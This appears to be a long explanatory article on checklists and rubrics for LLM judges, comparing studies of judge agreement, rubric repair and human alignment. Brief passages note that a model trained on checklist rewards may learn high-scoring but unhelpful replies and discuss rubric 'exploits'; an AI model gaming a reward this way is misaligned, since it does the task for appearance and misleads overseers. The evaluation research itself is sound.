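The two-option reply wins. If the author had left out the question about cost, the short reply would have won by 3/4 to 2/4. If the author had kept all five questions but counted length double instead of cost, the short reply would also have won, by 4/6 to 3/6. The answers to the remaining questions are the same in every version.

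The question about the travel page specifies which evidence counts, and the question about length sets a threshold. The word "helpful" leaves both to the judge. The author still chooses how to trade off cost against length, but that choice is now written in the checklist.

### One checklist for a quality or one for each request

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used one checklist for each quality, such as fluency, and applied it to every response. People first divided the quality into parts, which for the fluency of news summaries were formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. A language model doing this alone tended to confuse fluency with coherence. The researchers then wrote a first question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"

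GPT-4o expanded this set with questions that took a different angle (whether all sentences are complete) or went into more detail (whether proper nouns are spelled correctly). It also filtered out questions that repeated one another, belonged to a different quality or could be answered "yes" without indicating better text. This left about 25 questions per quality for summaries. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

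Other methods use a new checklist for each request. In TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes two to eight questions based on the user's instruction. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 challenging requests selected from more than a million chatbot conversations. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a separate checklist of five to ten questions for each request.

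A checklist written for one request can be much more specific than a general checklist for helpfulness. If a user asks for a 250-word letter, it can include a question about whether the letter is 250 words long, which would make no sense in the general checklist. But scores become harder to compare across requests, because a 0.8 for a letter and a 0.8 for a recipe come from different questions, which may not be equally hard to satisfy.

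Methods also differ in how they turn the answers into a verdict. CheckEval computes the score from the answers, so anyone can trace it back to them, but a quality that no question covers can't affect it. In WildBench's pairwise comparisons, the judge has the checklist but gives an overall verdict, with five options from "much better" to "much worse". *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) also uses the checklist to inform the judge's own decision. Such a judge can consider something the checklist omits, but it can also answer all five campus questions as in the table and still prefer the short reply, without stating how it weighted them.

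### Twelve judges with the same questions

Lee and colleagues tested their checklists with 12 judge models on SummEval and TopicalChat, the dataset of chat replies. They compared the checklists with G-Eval, a widely used method in which the judge gives one score on a rating scale. The table shows how much the judges agreed with each other on SummEval, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judges | Rating scale (G-Eval) | Checklist (CheckEval) |
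|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Three large open models | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Three medium open models | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Three small open models | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Three GPT models | 0.08 | 0.56 |

The gains are large, but they probably overstate how much better the judges agreed about the summaries. For CheckEval, alpha equals Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) to two decimals in every group, which suggests that both statistics compare individual yes-or-no answers. If almost every summary passes the question about spelling and fails one about transitions, judges who have noticed only that will agree far more often than they would by chance, even if they can't tell a good summary from a bad one. In a further analysis by Lee and colleagues, the change of answer format didn't account for the whole gain.

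Agreement with human ratings rose less. On SummEval, the checklist raised the rank correlation with human scores for all 12 judges, by amounts ranging from 0.01 for GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B to 0.27 for Mistral-Small. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50. The three judges that had already reached 0.50 with the rating scale gained at most 0.03. On TopicalChat, the checklist raised the correlation for ten judges and lowered it for two, including Mistral-Small, whose correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

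Most of the benefit seems to come from the questions people wrote. When Lee and colleagues left out the questions GPT-4o had added, the average correlation fell only from 0.48 to 0.46 on SummEval and from 0.55 to 0.53 on TopicalChat.

They also had three people answer the checklists for 20 summaries. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the original 1-to-5 ratings. The questions may have changed what people took the criteria to mean, but different people gave the two sets of scores, so ordinary disagreement could also explain the gap.

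Yes-or-no questions didn't remove disagreement among people either. When the three annotators judged the relevance of 100 summaries, their kappa was 0.53. Agreement was higher in *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing chatbots in which seven annotators read a dialogue and marked each checklist item as completed or failed. Their kappa was 0.73, and the automatic judge matched the majority on 558 of 600 items. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the higher agreement to the wording of the items, but it is at least easier to observe whether a character has completed a task than whether a summary is relevant.

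### Why "Is it clear?" settles nothing

*AutoChecklist* (2026), a paper on software that implements ten published checklist methods, presents yes-or-no answers as a way to avoid the subjectivity of rating scales. This works only if the question is specific.

An example from CheckEval shows the problem. Two people are chatting about a Creed concert so bad that audience members sued, and a Foo Fighters concert so loud that it registered on New Zealand's seismic monitors. The chatbot replies that it thinks it has heard that before and "it was really cool". Mistral-Large answered eight questions about the naturalness of this reply. It answered "yes" to "Is the overall message clear and easy to understand?" and to a question about whether the reply avoided ambiguous terms.

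But "it" could refer to either concert. A judge who takes "clear" to mean "written in simple words" will answer "yes", while one who takes it to mean that the reader can tell what the speaker is talking about may answer "no". The question has the same two readings as the original criterion. The reply scored 0.88, and human raters gave it full marks for naturalness, so the overall verdict may well be right, but we can't tell from the "yes" what the judge checked.

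The yes-or-no format doesn't set a threshold for "yes" either. Suppose two judges both think a reply deserves 3 out of 5 for clarity, but one says "yes" to anything from 3 upwards and the other only from 4 upwards. They would give the reply the same rating but different yes-or-no answers. If they both said "yes" from 2 upwards, they would agree on nearly every reply, but the question would hardly distinguish between replies.

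For the campus request, an author could instead write "Does the reply name the stop where the user should board the bus?" Two judges will almost always give the same answer. But the question covers only one thing that makes directions clear, and it is irrelevant to a reply that recommends walking. Replacing "clear" with a few such questions also narrows the criterion, as did the score descriptions that rewarded a list of options.

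*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, requires the model that writes its checklists to be this specific. The model may write "Identifies AQP4 depolarization as a candidate mechanism", which names a particular protein, but not "Discusses the mechanism well".

A model told to be specific can still write vague checklist questions. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to use concrete wording and avoid vague language. For a request about working productively from home, it wrote "Are the suggestions in the response actionable and clear?" This question is vague and tests two things at once. When they asked for a checklist 50% longer, GPT-4o added a better question about whether the response gives guidance on setting goals or prioritising tasks.

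### Six ways of writing a checklist

That request came from a larger experiment on when checklists help. Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways:

- a baseline, with yes-or-no questions about the essential requirements of the request
- the baseline with half as many questions
- the baseline with one and a half times as many questions
- a more specific version that takes possible answers into account, as in "Did the response simplify the derivative correctly to 4x + 5?"
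- a revised version, for which GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its own baseline checklist
- a version that uses TICK's prompt without its examples

Eight judges, from small open models to GPT-4o, used these checklists for two tasks. In the pairwise task, they chose the better response in 885 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset that includes pairs designed to mislead LLM judges. In direct scoring, they rated 250 responses from InfoBench from 1 to 5. Each judge answered every question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave an overall verdict, so the answers didn't determine the verdict.

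The researchers also tried using checklists only where the judge gave inconsistent evaluations. Each judge first evaluated every case ten times without a checklist. If it chose one response seven times and the other three times, the case had an inconsistency of 3. The judge then received the checklist only if the inconsistency reached a set threshold. For direct scoring, the researchers measured inconsistency by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

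In the pairwise task, this selective use led to a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three such improvements. In direct scoring, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly.

Differences in how closely the human raters agreed may explain part of this contrast. On LLMBar, annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. On InfoBench, the correlation between the experts' scores was only 0.353 for the easier requests and 0.519 for the harder ones, so the judges again had no reliable score to match. Direct scoring also had fewer cases, which makes a small improvement harder to detect.

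Selective use also cannot correct consistent errors. The judge gets the checklist only when its choices vary across repeated trials, so a judge that picks the wrong response ten times out of ten never gets it.

No single way of writing the checklist worked best for every judge and task. GPT-4o did best with the more specific version in both tasks, while several smaller judges did best with TICK's prompt in the pairwise task. Six of the eight judges did worst in the pairwise task with no checklist. In direct scoring, every judge got both its best and its worst result with some kind of checklist. A developer would therefore have to test checklists on the judge and task in question.

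To find out which questions helped, the researchers removed them one at a time from checklists that had moved the LLMBar verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest judge, away from the human ones. Removing the question brought the judge closer to the human verdict in 42% of cases. But when the researchers read a sample of these seemingly harmful questions, they considered more than 85% usable. Most of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same requests.

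Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that human evaluations may be inconsistent and need better criteria. That is possible, but noise could produce much the same pattern. If removing a question randomly raises or lowers an average of noisy verdicts, nearly half of all questions will look harmful, however good they are. They note that the individual effects were generally small, which is also consistent with noise.

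### Frozen checklists for unsolved questions

A fixed checklist is particularly useful when there is no correct answer to compare a response with. Jeong's 12,553 research questions are all unsolved, so a good answer has to report what researchers know, cite evidence and admit what remains open. A language model writes five to eight items for each question, and the checklist is then frozen, so every judge applies the same items to every answer. Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3. The judge gives it a verdict v of 1 if the answer meets the item, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

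score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

where n is the number of items. The partial verdict makes this a slightly looser format than a strict yes-or-no checklist.

Jeong first asked judges to score answers on a few abstract dimensions, using a continuous scale. With the frozen checklists, the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. Jeong attributes the gain to freezing, which makes all judges assess the same things instead of relying on their own ideas of a good answer. But the new method also replaced the abstract dimensions with specific items and the continuous scale with three verdicts. Isolating the effect of freezing would require a comparison with judges who each write their own equally specific checklist.

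The correlation is only between LLM judges, and Jeong has left a comparison with biomedical experts for later work. Judges can also still disagree about whether a question was solved, which Jeong defines as the answer scoring at least 0.5. When a judge from a different model family re-graded 2,498 answers, the two judges' decisions about which questions were solved had a kappa of 0.65.

One of Jeong's checklists shows how much a score depends on the formula. It grades answers to the question of whether therapies that target the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The items (shortened) and weights below are Jeong's, and the two answers are invented.

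| Item | Weight | Cautious answer | Overconfident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions better sleep or orexin-blocking drugs as ways to improve clearance | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the position of the protein AQP4 as a target | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Acknowledges that no therapy aimed at this system has entered Alzheimer's trials | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that better clearance may not be enough in humans | 3 | 1 | 0 |
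| Cites real preclinical evidence | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not claim that such therapies are proven in humans | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not invent trial results or citations | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 11/18 = 0.61 | 9/18 = 0.50 |

Both answers count as solving the question. The cautious one names no mechanism and cites no evidence. The overconfident one describes real animal research and then claims that the therapies work in people, which is the error this checklist was meant to catch. Jeong says the conclusions about which models are better don't depend on the cutoff of 0.5. But the cutoff does matter when judging whether a particular answer is acceptable, and there, failing the item about unproven therapies should probably fail the whole answer.

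### A single rubric against four alternatives

The checklists so far mostly replaced short or abstract instructions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, started from a detailed rubric with a description of every possible score. They compared five methods:

- Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
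- List of items: the judge decides whether a response meets each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program chooses their weights by minimising the error on 85 artificial examples.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric with more structure and detail.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for a better prompt, again with artificial examples.

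Five judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded four datasets that experts had already scored. BioTAQ contains 48 answers to technical biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA contains records of models trying to order DNA through a company's software. PERSUADE contains school essays, and HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. The table averages their results over the five judges.

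| Dataset | Method that splits the rubric | Error with single rubric | Error with split rubric | Judges that did better with the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTAQ | List of items | 0.168 | 0.146 | 3 of 5 |
| TwistDNA | List of items | 0.058 | 0.092 | None |
| PERSUADE | Criteria decomposition | 0.129 | 0.156 | None |
| HarmBench | Criteria decomposition | 0.119 | 0.257 | None |

The single rubric did better than the checklists on three of the four datasets. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default, partly because it is the cheapest. Their headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to weaker baseline judges, not relative to the checklists. The more elaborate methods often did even worse. Metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench from 0.098 to 0.436, although it made almost no difference on PERSUADE.

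The list of items helped the three smaller judges on BioTAQ. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rose slightly. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to keep track of many items at once, but warn that most of these differences could be due to chance. Because the experts' scoring guides already listed the items, the experiment mainly compares answering them together with answering them separately. Other results on this are mixed. Huynh and colleagues found that separate calls greatly improved GPT-4o's agreement with experts on instruction following, whereas Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in a pilot test and put several questions in each prompt to save money.

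The scoring rule may have contributed to the large loss on HarmBench. Three people each decided whether a response carried out the harmful request, and their votes gave a score from 0 to 3. Most people would treat compliance as close to all or nothing, but a weighted sum of subcriteria gives partial credit, so a refusal that discusses the topic at length could score in the middle of the scale. Dev and colleagues instead suspect that the method fitted its artificial examples too closely.

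These results are compatible with CheckEval's. An essay rubric that describes every score from 1 to 6 already supplies much of what a checklist would add to a single word such as "relevance". The studies also measure success differently. CheckEval uses rank correlations, which can be high if the share of "yes" answers puts texts in the right order, even when the scores differ from an expert's, while the RAND study checks whether the scores match.

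### What a high score can hide

A third reply to the campus request is "Take the bus. Walking is free but slower." It names two ways to travel, mentions a cost, recommends one option and uses eight words, so it scores 6/6 if the travel page confirms the bus. But a visitor who doesn't know where the bus stops still can't act on it, and none of the five questions checks for that. If a checklist is used as the reward in training, a model may learn to produce replies like this.

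Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, evaluated agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. For each task, a model wrote a checklist from the instructions and the official tests, without seeing any attempt. A judge then read the log of an attempt and answered each item. In one spreadsheet task, the log supported all nine items, but the saved file failed the official test. They can add the official result as a tenth item, which lowers the score to 0.90.

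Their checklists were still better than an overall judgement at separating successful attempts from failed ones. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, the checklists score the successful one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the overall judgement and 50% for guessing.

Qin and colleagues also let the judge abstain on an item when the log contains too little evidence, and they leave these items out of the score. An attempt with six items met, one failed and two undecided scores 6/7, or 0.86, whereas counting the undecided items as failures would give 6/9, or 0.67. They report both the score and the number of items the judge could decide, so readers can see when a high score is based on few items.

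A checklist question can be about the right subject and still miss a fault in the answer. Jeong's checklists include items about citing real evidence, and a separate check was used to find citations of papers that don't support the claim. Answers with such a citation met the evidence item about as often as answers without one. One good citation can be enough for a "yes", and 73% of the answers that met the item despite a wrong citation also cited a paper that did support its claim.

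Adding up separate answers also ignores how the parts of a response affect one another. If the bus in the two-option reply no longer runs, that reply loses one point and scores 3/6, the same as a short reply with a working route. The point for mentioning the cost offsets the point lost for the false route. A larger weight on accuracy would help, but a false route also makes the recommendation and the brevity less valuable, which fixed weights can't capture. Lee and colleagues describe a similar limit for long texts, where neither "yes" nor "no" describes well a response whose first half is coherent and whose second half is not.

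People may also value something in a response that its checklist doesn't capture. In *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, human evaluators scored answers with a rubric, completed a checklist and ranked the answers by preference. They agreed with one another most on the checklist, but their preferences matched their rubric scores more closely than the checklist results.

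The checklist may have left out qualities that made an answer good as a whole, such as sound judgement about which issue matters most. Or the evaluators may have preferred well-written answers that lacked something the executive needed, in which case the checklist result was correct. We can't tell which explanation is right from the rubric scores, because an evaluator who already likes an answer may score it generously. Researchers could show the evaluators the answers on which their preference and the checklist disagree, and ask whether they want to change their ranking or add a question to the checklist.

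## Repair experiments: rewriting or removing the clauses on which judges disagree

If several judge models disagree on one clause of a rubric, they may be interpreting it differently. Their disagreement could then show an author which clauses to repair, without anyone labeling new responses. But judges also disagree on borderline responses. Even when a clause is ambiguous, their disagreement doesn't show which interpretation is right.

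### Editing the contested clauses

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, turned this idea into a procedure and tested it on SummEval, HealthBench and USR, a set of human ratings of TopicalChat replies. The procedure has five steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each criterion into clauses. HealthBench is the exception, since its 34 criteria already serve as the clauses of one rubric.
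2. Five judges mark each clause as passed, failed or not applicable on a sample of responses, and give their reasons.
3. A program calculates how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts on each clause. Five judges form ten pairs, so a split of three to two counts as disagreement in six of them.
4. The program selects the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five at a time and never more than half of the clauses.
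5. The editor reads the disputed responses and the judges' reasons, then rewrites each selected clause once. Where the sample allows, it adds one or two pairs of examples, each with a response that every judge passed and a response that every judge failed.

The judges were three Claude models (including the one that edited the rubric), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored a separate set of responses with the edited rubric, and Han and Kim brought in human ratings only after that.

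Huynh and colleagues found that examples and context can raise agreement on their own, so a rise in agreement after these edits wouldn't show that choosing the contested clauses mattered. As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor, with the same instructions, rewrite an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those the program had not selected. Each version had 23 edited clauses across the three datasets.

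Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses and tests before collecting any of the 129,770 judgements in the evaluation. They kept this record themselves instead of filing it with an outside registry. They counted a change in agreement among judges as an effect only if Krippendorff's alpha rose by at least 0.05 and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table gives the changes, with the intervals in brackets.

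| Dataset | Judge agreement, compared with the original rubric | Judge agreement, compared with the control | Human agreement, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

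Kendall's tau measures the judges' agreement with humans on SummEval, and Spearman's rho measures it on USR. For HealthBench the measure is macro F1, which averages how well the judges reproduce the physicians' "met" and "not met" verdicts.

On SummEval, the procedure increased agreement among the judges, as intended, and editing other clauses produced little of the gain. The judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change, and the interval makes an improvement of more than about 0.02 unlikely. Han and Kim didn't test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

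The other two datasets met none of the criteria for an effect. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench, which looks significant in the table, is not significant after correcting for the nine tests. HealthBench was also a weak test of the procedure, because the five edited criteria covered only 15% of the cases and received no examples. Physicians also often disagree with one another on this benchmark, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

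On SummEval, splitting the original rubric into a list of clauses without changing its wording lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556. Relative to that list version, editing the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.090, and editing the control clauses raised it by 0.016.

The judges agreed with humans more after edits to the control clauses than after edits to the contested ones. On SummEval, their tau with the experts was 0.516 after the control edits and 0.494 after the contested-clause edits. Agreement was also higher after the control edits on the other two datasets, but the intervals for all three differences include zero. The editor was able to add examples to 16 control clauses but only 12 contested ones, which could explain part of the difference.

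### How judges can converge on the wrong reading

The word "complete" in the campus rubric shows how judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with human raters. Suppose three of five judges take it to mean "covering the available ways to travel" and pass the two-option reply. The other two take it to mean "containing everything the user needs" and fail the reply for not saying where the bus stops. The human raters all took it the second way.

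| Rubric | Pairs of judges that agree | Judges that match the human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Editor writes in the first reading | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Editor writes in the second reading | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

Both edits make the judges agree perfectly. The editor's input includes the judges' reasons but not the raters', so it cannot determine which edit the raters would accept. If it follows the majority of judges, it will choose the wrong one here. Han and Kim also point out that the editor belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, and may favour wording that those judges interpret the same way.

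An average change near zero on SummEval fits this account if some edits adopted the experts' reading and others moved away from it. It could also arise because Han and Kim compared the experts with the average of the five judges' scores. Averaging already cancels many of the differences between judges, so making the judges agree may do little to improve their average, even if no edit adopts a wrong reading. On SummEval, the edits made Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more consistent when it scored the same item again, but made Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 less consistent.

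The human ratings also predate the edits, so they can't show whether an edit replaced the target. Checking that would take new ratings from people who had read the edited clauses.

Some repairs carry no such risk. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a trial before the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions. It correctly explained that the reply failed, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna recorded the same verdict without an explanation. An author could reword the criterion so that "met" clearly means "asks nothing", and nobody who accepts the criterion would object. But the program did not select this criterion for editing, and it would have had no disagreement to detect if all five judges had made the same mistake.

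Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the open clauses, then settling them with a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions. For "complete", that could mean showing a few raters the two-option reply and asking whether the missing bus stop matters.

### Agreement among models as evidence

Judges can agree because they all recognise good responses or because they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five judges is right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right in

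0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) = 99.9%

of cases. If they always err together, a unanimous verdict is right only 80% of the time, even though this second panel has the higher agreement.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how far real judges fall short of people in this way. Three people and five model judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. This let the researchers compare agreement between judges, between people, and between judges and people. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

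| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, two judges agree as closely as two people do, but a judge and a person agree only 58% as well as two people. Agreement between judges is therefore not enough to show that they could replace people. A judge and a person agree 66% as well as two people on hallucinations and 88% as well on task quality, which asks whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check.

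Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Mukherjee and colleagues compared averaged judge scores with the mean of two human raters, with a third rater as the benchmark. They report angles, whose cosines are the correlations given here. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the two raters' mean is about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for the average of five judges, and 0.43 for the third rater. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gives about 0.40. Averaging removes the errors that differ between judges but leaves the ones they share. On task quality, though, the average of just two judges matches the two raters' mean better than the third rater does.

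This evidence gives stronger reason to distrust consensus than to accept any particular explanation of the gap. The judges may not notice what people care about, or they may notice it and give it less weight. The contrast between kinds of criteria also rests on only one checkable criterion, and the label "subjective" does not fit hallucinations well, since whether an answer invents a fact is partly a factual matter. The amount by which judge agreement exceeded human agreement ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu, so its size in English is uncertain.

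On a second benchmark, covering health advice, Mukherjee and colleagues tried to improve the judges through prompting and training. Only the two methods that added human-rated examples to the prompts improved agreement with people on all four criteria, and the researchers tried those methods on just one model. The result is still consistent with Han and Kim's advice, because the examples give information about how people read the criteria, which adding more judges can't provide.

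### Removing the contested criteria

An author can also delete a contested criterion instead of rewriting it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this with an estimate of how consistently judges can apply each criterion, which they call its measurability:

measurability = (1 + number of unanimous cases) / (2 + number of cases)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a criterion from getting an extreme estimate when judges have applied it to only a few responses. If all three judges agree on 9 of 10 responses, the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, and the criterion passes the strictest threshold of 0.80. If they agree on only 8, the estimate is 0.75 and the criterion is removed.

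This is more lenient than an earlier method, which kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every response. Suppose three judges each err independently on 4.5% of responses. They will agree on 0.955³ + 0.045³ = 87% of responses, so the earlier method would keep a criterion about 25% of the time with ten responses and about 6% of the time with twenty. A criterion with the same wording is therefore less likely to be kept as the benchmark grows.

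The results look better than Han and Kim's. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, removing criteria with low measurability raised Cohen's kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Kappa rose to about 0.97 on two groups of financial tasks, but other language models supplied the reference labels there, so those results aren't evidence that filtering brings judges closer to people.

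In JudgmentBench, removing a criterion also removes its human labels, so kappa before and after filtering is computed on different sets of criteria. Kappa can therefore rise because the hardest criteria are gone, even if the judge is no better at scoring the rest. Han and Kim kept every human rating in the comparison, so their edited rubric could not gain by avoiding difficult cases.

The criteria that the filter removes matter as much as the rise in kappa. On the financial tasks, it kept 286 of 624 criteria in one group and 81 of 195 in the other. Suppose a legal rubric includes "cites the governing statute" and "deals fairly with the strongest counterargument". Judges will probably agree more often on the first, and a filter may delete the second. The remaining rubric would be easier to apply, but it would reward a memo that cites the statute and ignores the other side. Deleting the second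 criterion narrows what the rubric measures without clarifying what counts as dealing fairly with a counterargument. Deletion makes more sense when another criterion already covers the same quality.

Chen and colleagues distinguish between a criterion that judges can apply consistently and one that experts would endorse, and their results support the distinction. A criterion's measurability correlated with its agreement with the reference labels at 0.589 and 0.558 on the two groups of financial tasks, where models supplied those labels, but at only 0.127 on JudgmentBench. On JudgmentBench, the judges also gave positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and filtering did not fully remove this mismatch. Chen and colleagues warn that judges with similar training may share errors, which would make a bad criterion look measurable.

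### Rewriting a rule or specifying how to read it

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrow two remedies from law in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. Legislatures and agencies can rewrite an unclear rule, while courts can keep the text and interpret it using general principles called canons. The researchers tested both remedies on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution, a list of principles for training its Claude models. Judges decided whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

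For the rewriting experiment, one judge model applied each rule under 12 different interpretive instructions. He and colleagues measured disagreement between the 12 verdicts by their entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of "complies" verdicts. Entropy is 0 if all 12 verdicts agree, 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. A smaller model then proposed new versions of the five rules with the highest entropy, and the researchers looked for versions that lowered it. The table gives the main change in each rule and the average entropy on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had kept for testing.

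| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and related rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
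| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first revision changes what the rule requires. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one. A literal reader could say the reply breaks the original rule, since the recipe does nothing to oppose torture. A reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. Under the revised rule, both readers would pass the recipe, but they would also pass a neutral account of a dictator's prisons, though the original rule arguably forbids it.

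The revision may still be an improvement, because few people want a rule that requires a recipe to oppose torture. The problem probably arose when He and colleagues turned Anthropic's principles, which are used to choose between two responses, into requirements that every response must meet. A recipe doesn't have to mention torture under a principle that only favours whichever response opposes it more. The revision may therefore have corrected a fault in the adapted rule while weakening the original principle.

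To guard against changes of meaning, the researchers asked seven people to compare the versions and chose revisions in which most of the seven saw no substantial shift. One of their two rewriting methods also penalised revisions that changed many characters. This is a crude safeguard, since inserting "not" changes only a few characters and can reverse a rule. He and colleagues cite the torture rule as an example of a subtle shift in meaning, although their discussion swaps the old and new wordings. They acknowledge that consistent judgements may not match the rulemaker's intent, and they had no human verdicts on compliance to test the revised rules against.

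In the second experiment, the rules stayed the same and five different models served as judges. The researchers chose the five rules on which these models disagreed most and gave all the judges the same interpretive instruction. A narrow reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose. Negative implication treats a list in a rule as complete, so the rule doesn't cover anything the list omits. The table gives the average entropy of the judges' verdicts.

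| Instruction | Assumptions about the user | Equality | Caution | Humanity's benefit | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Narrow reading | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Broad reading | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Negative implication | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

No instruction worked best for every rule. On the rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, the narrow and broad readings both reduced disagreement, although they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same response. Lower entropy therefore gives no reason to prefer either reading. Choosing a canon, which seems procedural, can also settle what the rule requires.

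Canons have an advantage over silent rewriting because the rule stays as written and the instruction for reading it is a separate text that others can criticise. That answers part of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' complaint that a model's reading of a policy often leaves no trace. Someone still has to justify the choice of canon, and models tend to read rules broadly when they aren't told how to read them.

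### Repairs that use human preferences

Roy and colleagues start from data on which of two responses people preferred. A model extracts criteria that distinguish the responses and merges similar ones into a rubric. The researchers then check whether the rubric is well constructed, with observable criteria that each test one thing. They also check whether judges apply it consistently, whether it helps judges predict human preferences, and whether it is hard to exploit.

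None of the six methods for producing rubrics did best on all four properties. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement among judges (alpha of 0.32) but predicted the most human preferences (68.7%). AgentEval had the highest agreement (alpha of 0.58) and predicted 68.2%. Choosing AgentEval over Auto-Rubric for its higher agreement would not have improved the prediction of human preferences.

Roy and colleagues then repaired their own rubrics in two ways. In the first, they kept only the criteria on which the response that people preferred usually scored higher. A criterion about length might distinguish the responses in many pairs, but if people prefer the longer response only half the time, it does little to predict their preference. In the second, a model edited the text of criteria that had let bad responses score high. The model could add a condition for when the criterion applies, a maximum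 score for responses with a certain fault, or a clause naming something the judge must not reward. One version of this repair kept edits only if they didn't reduce judge agreement on a development set.

| Rubric | Judge agreement (alpha) | Human preferences predicted | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Selected by human preferences | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
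| Edited against exploits, with agreement protected | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |
| Edited against exploits only | 0.488 | 64.8% | 29.9% |

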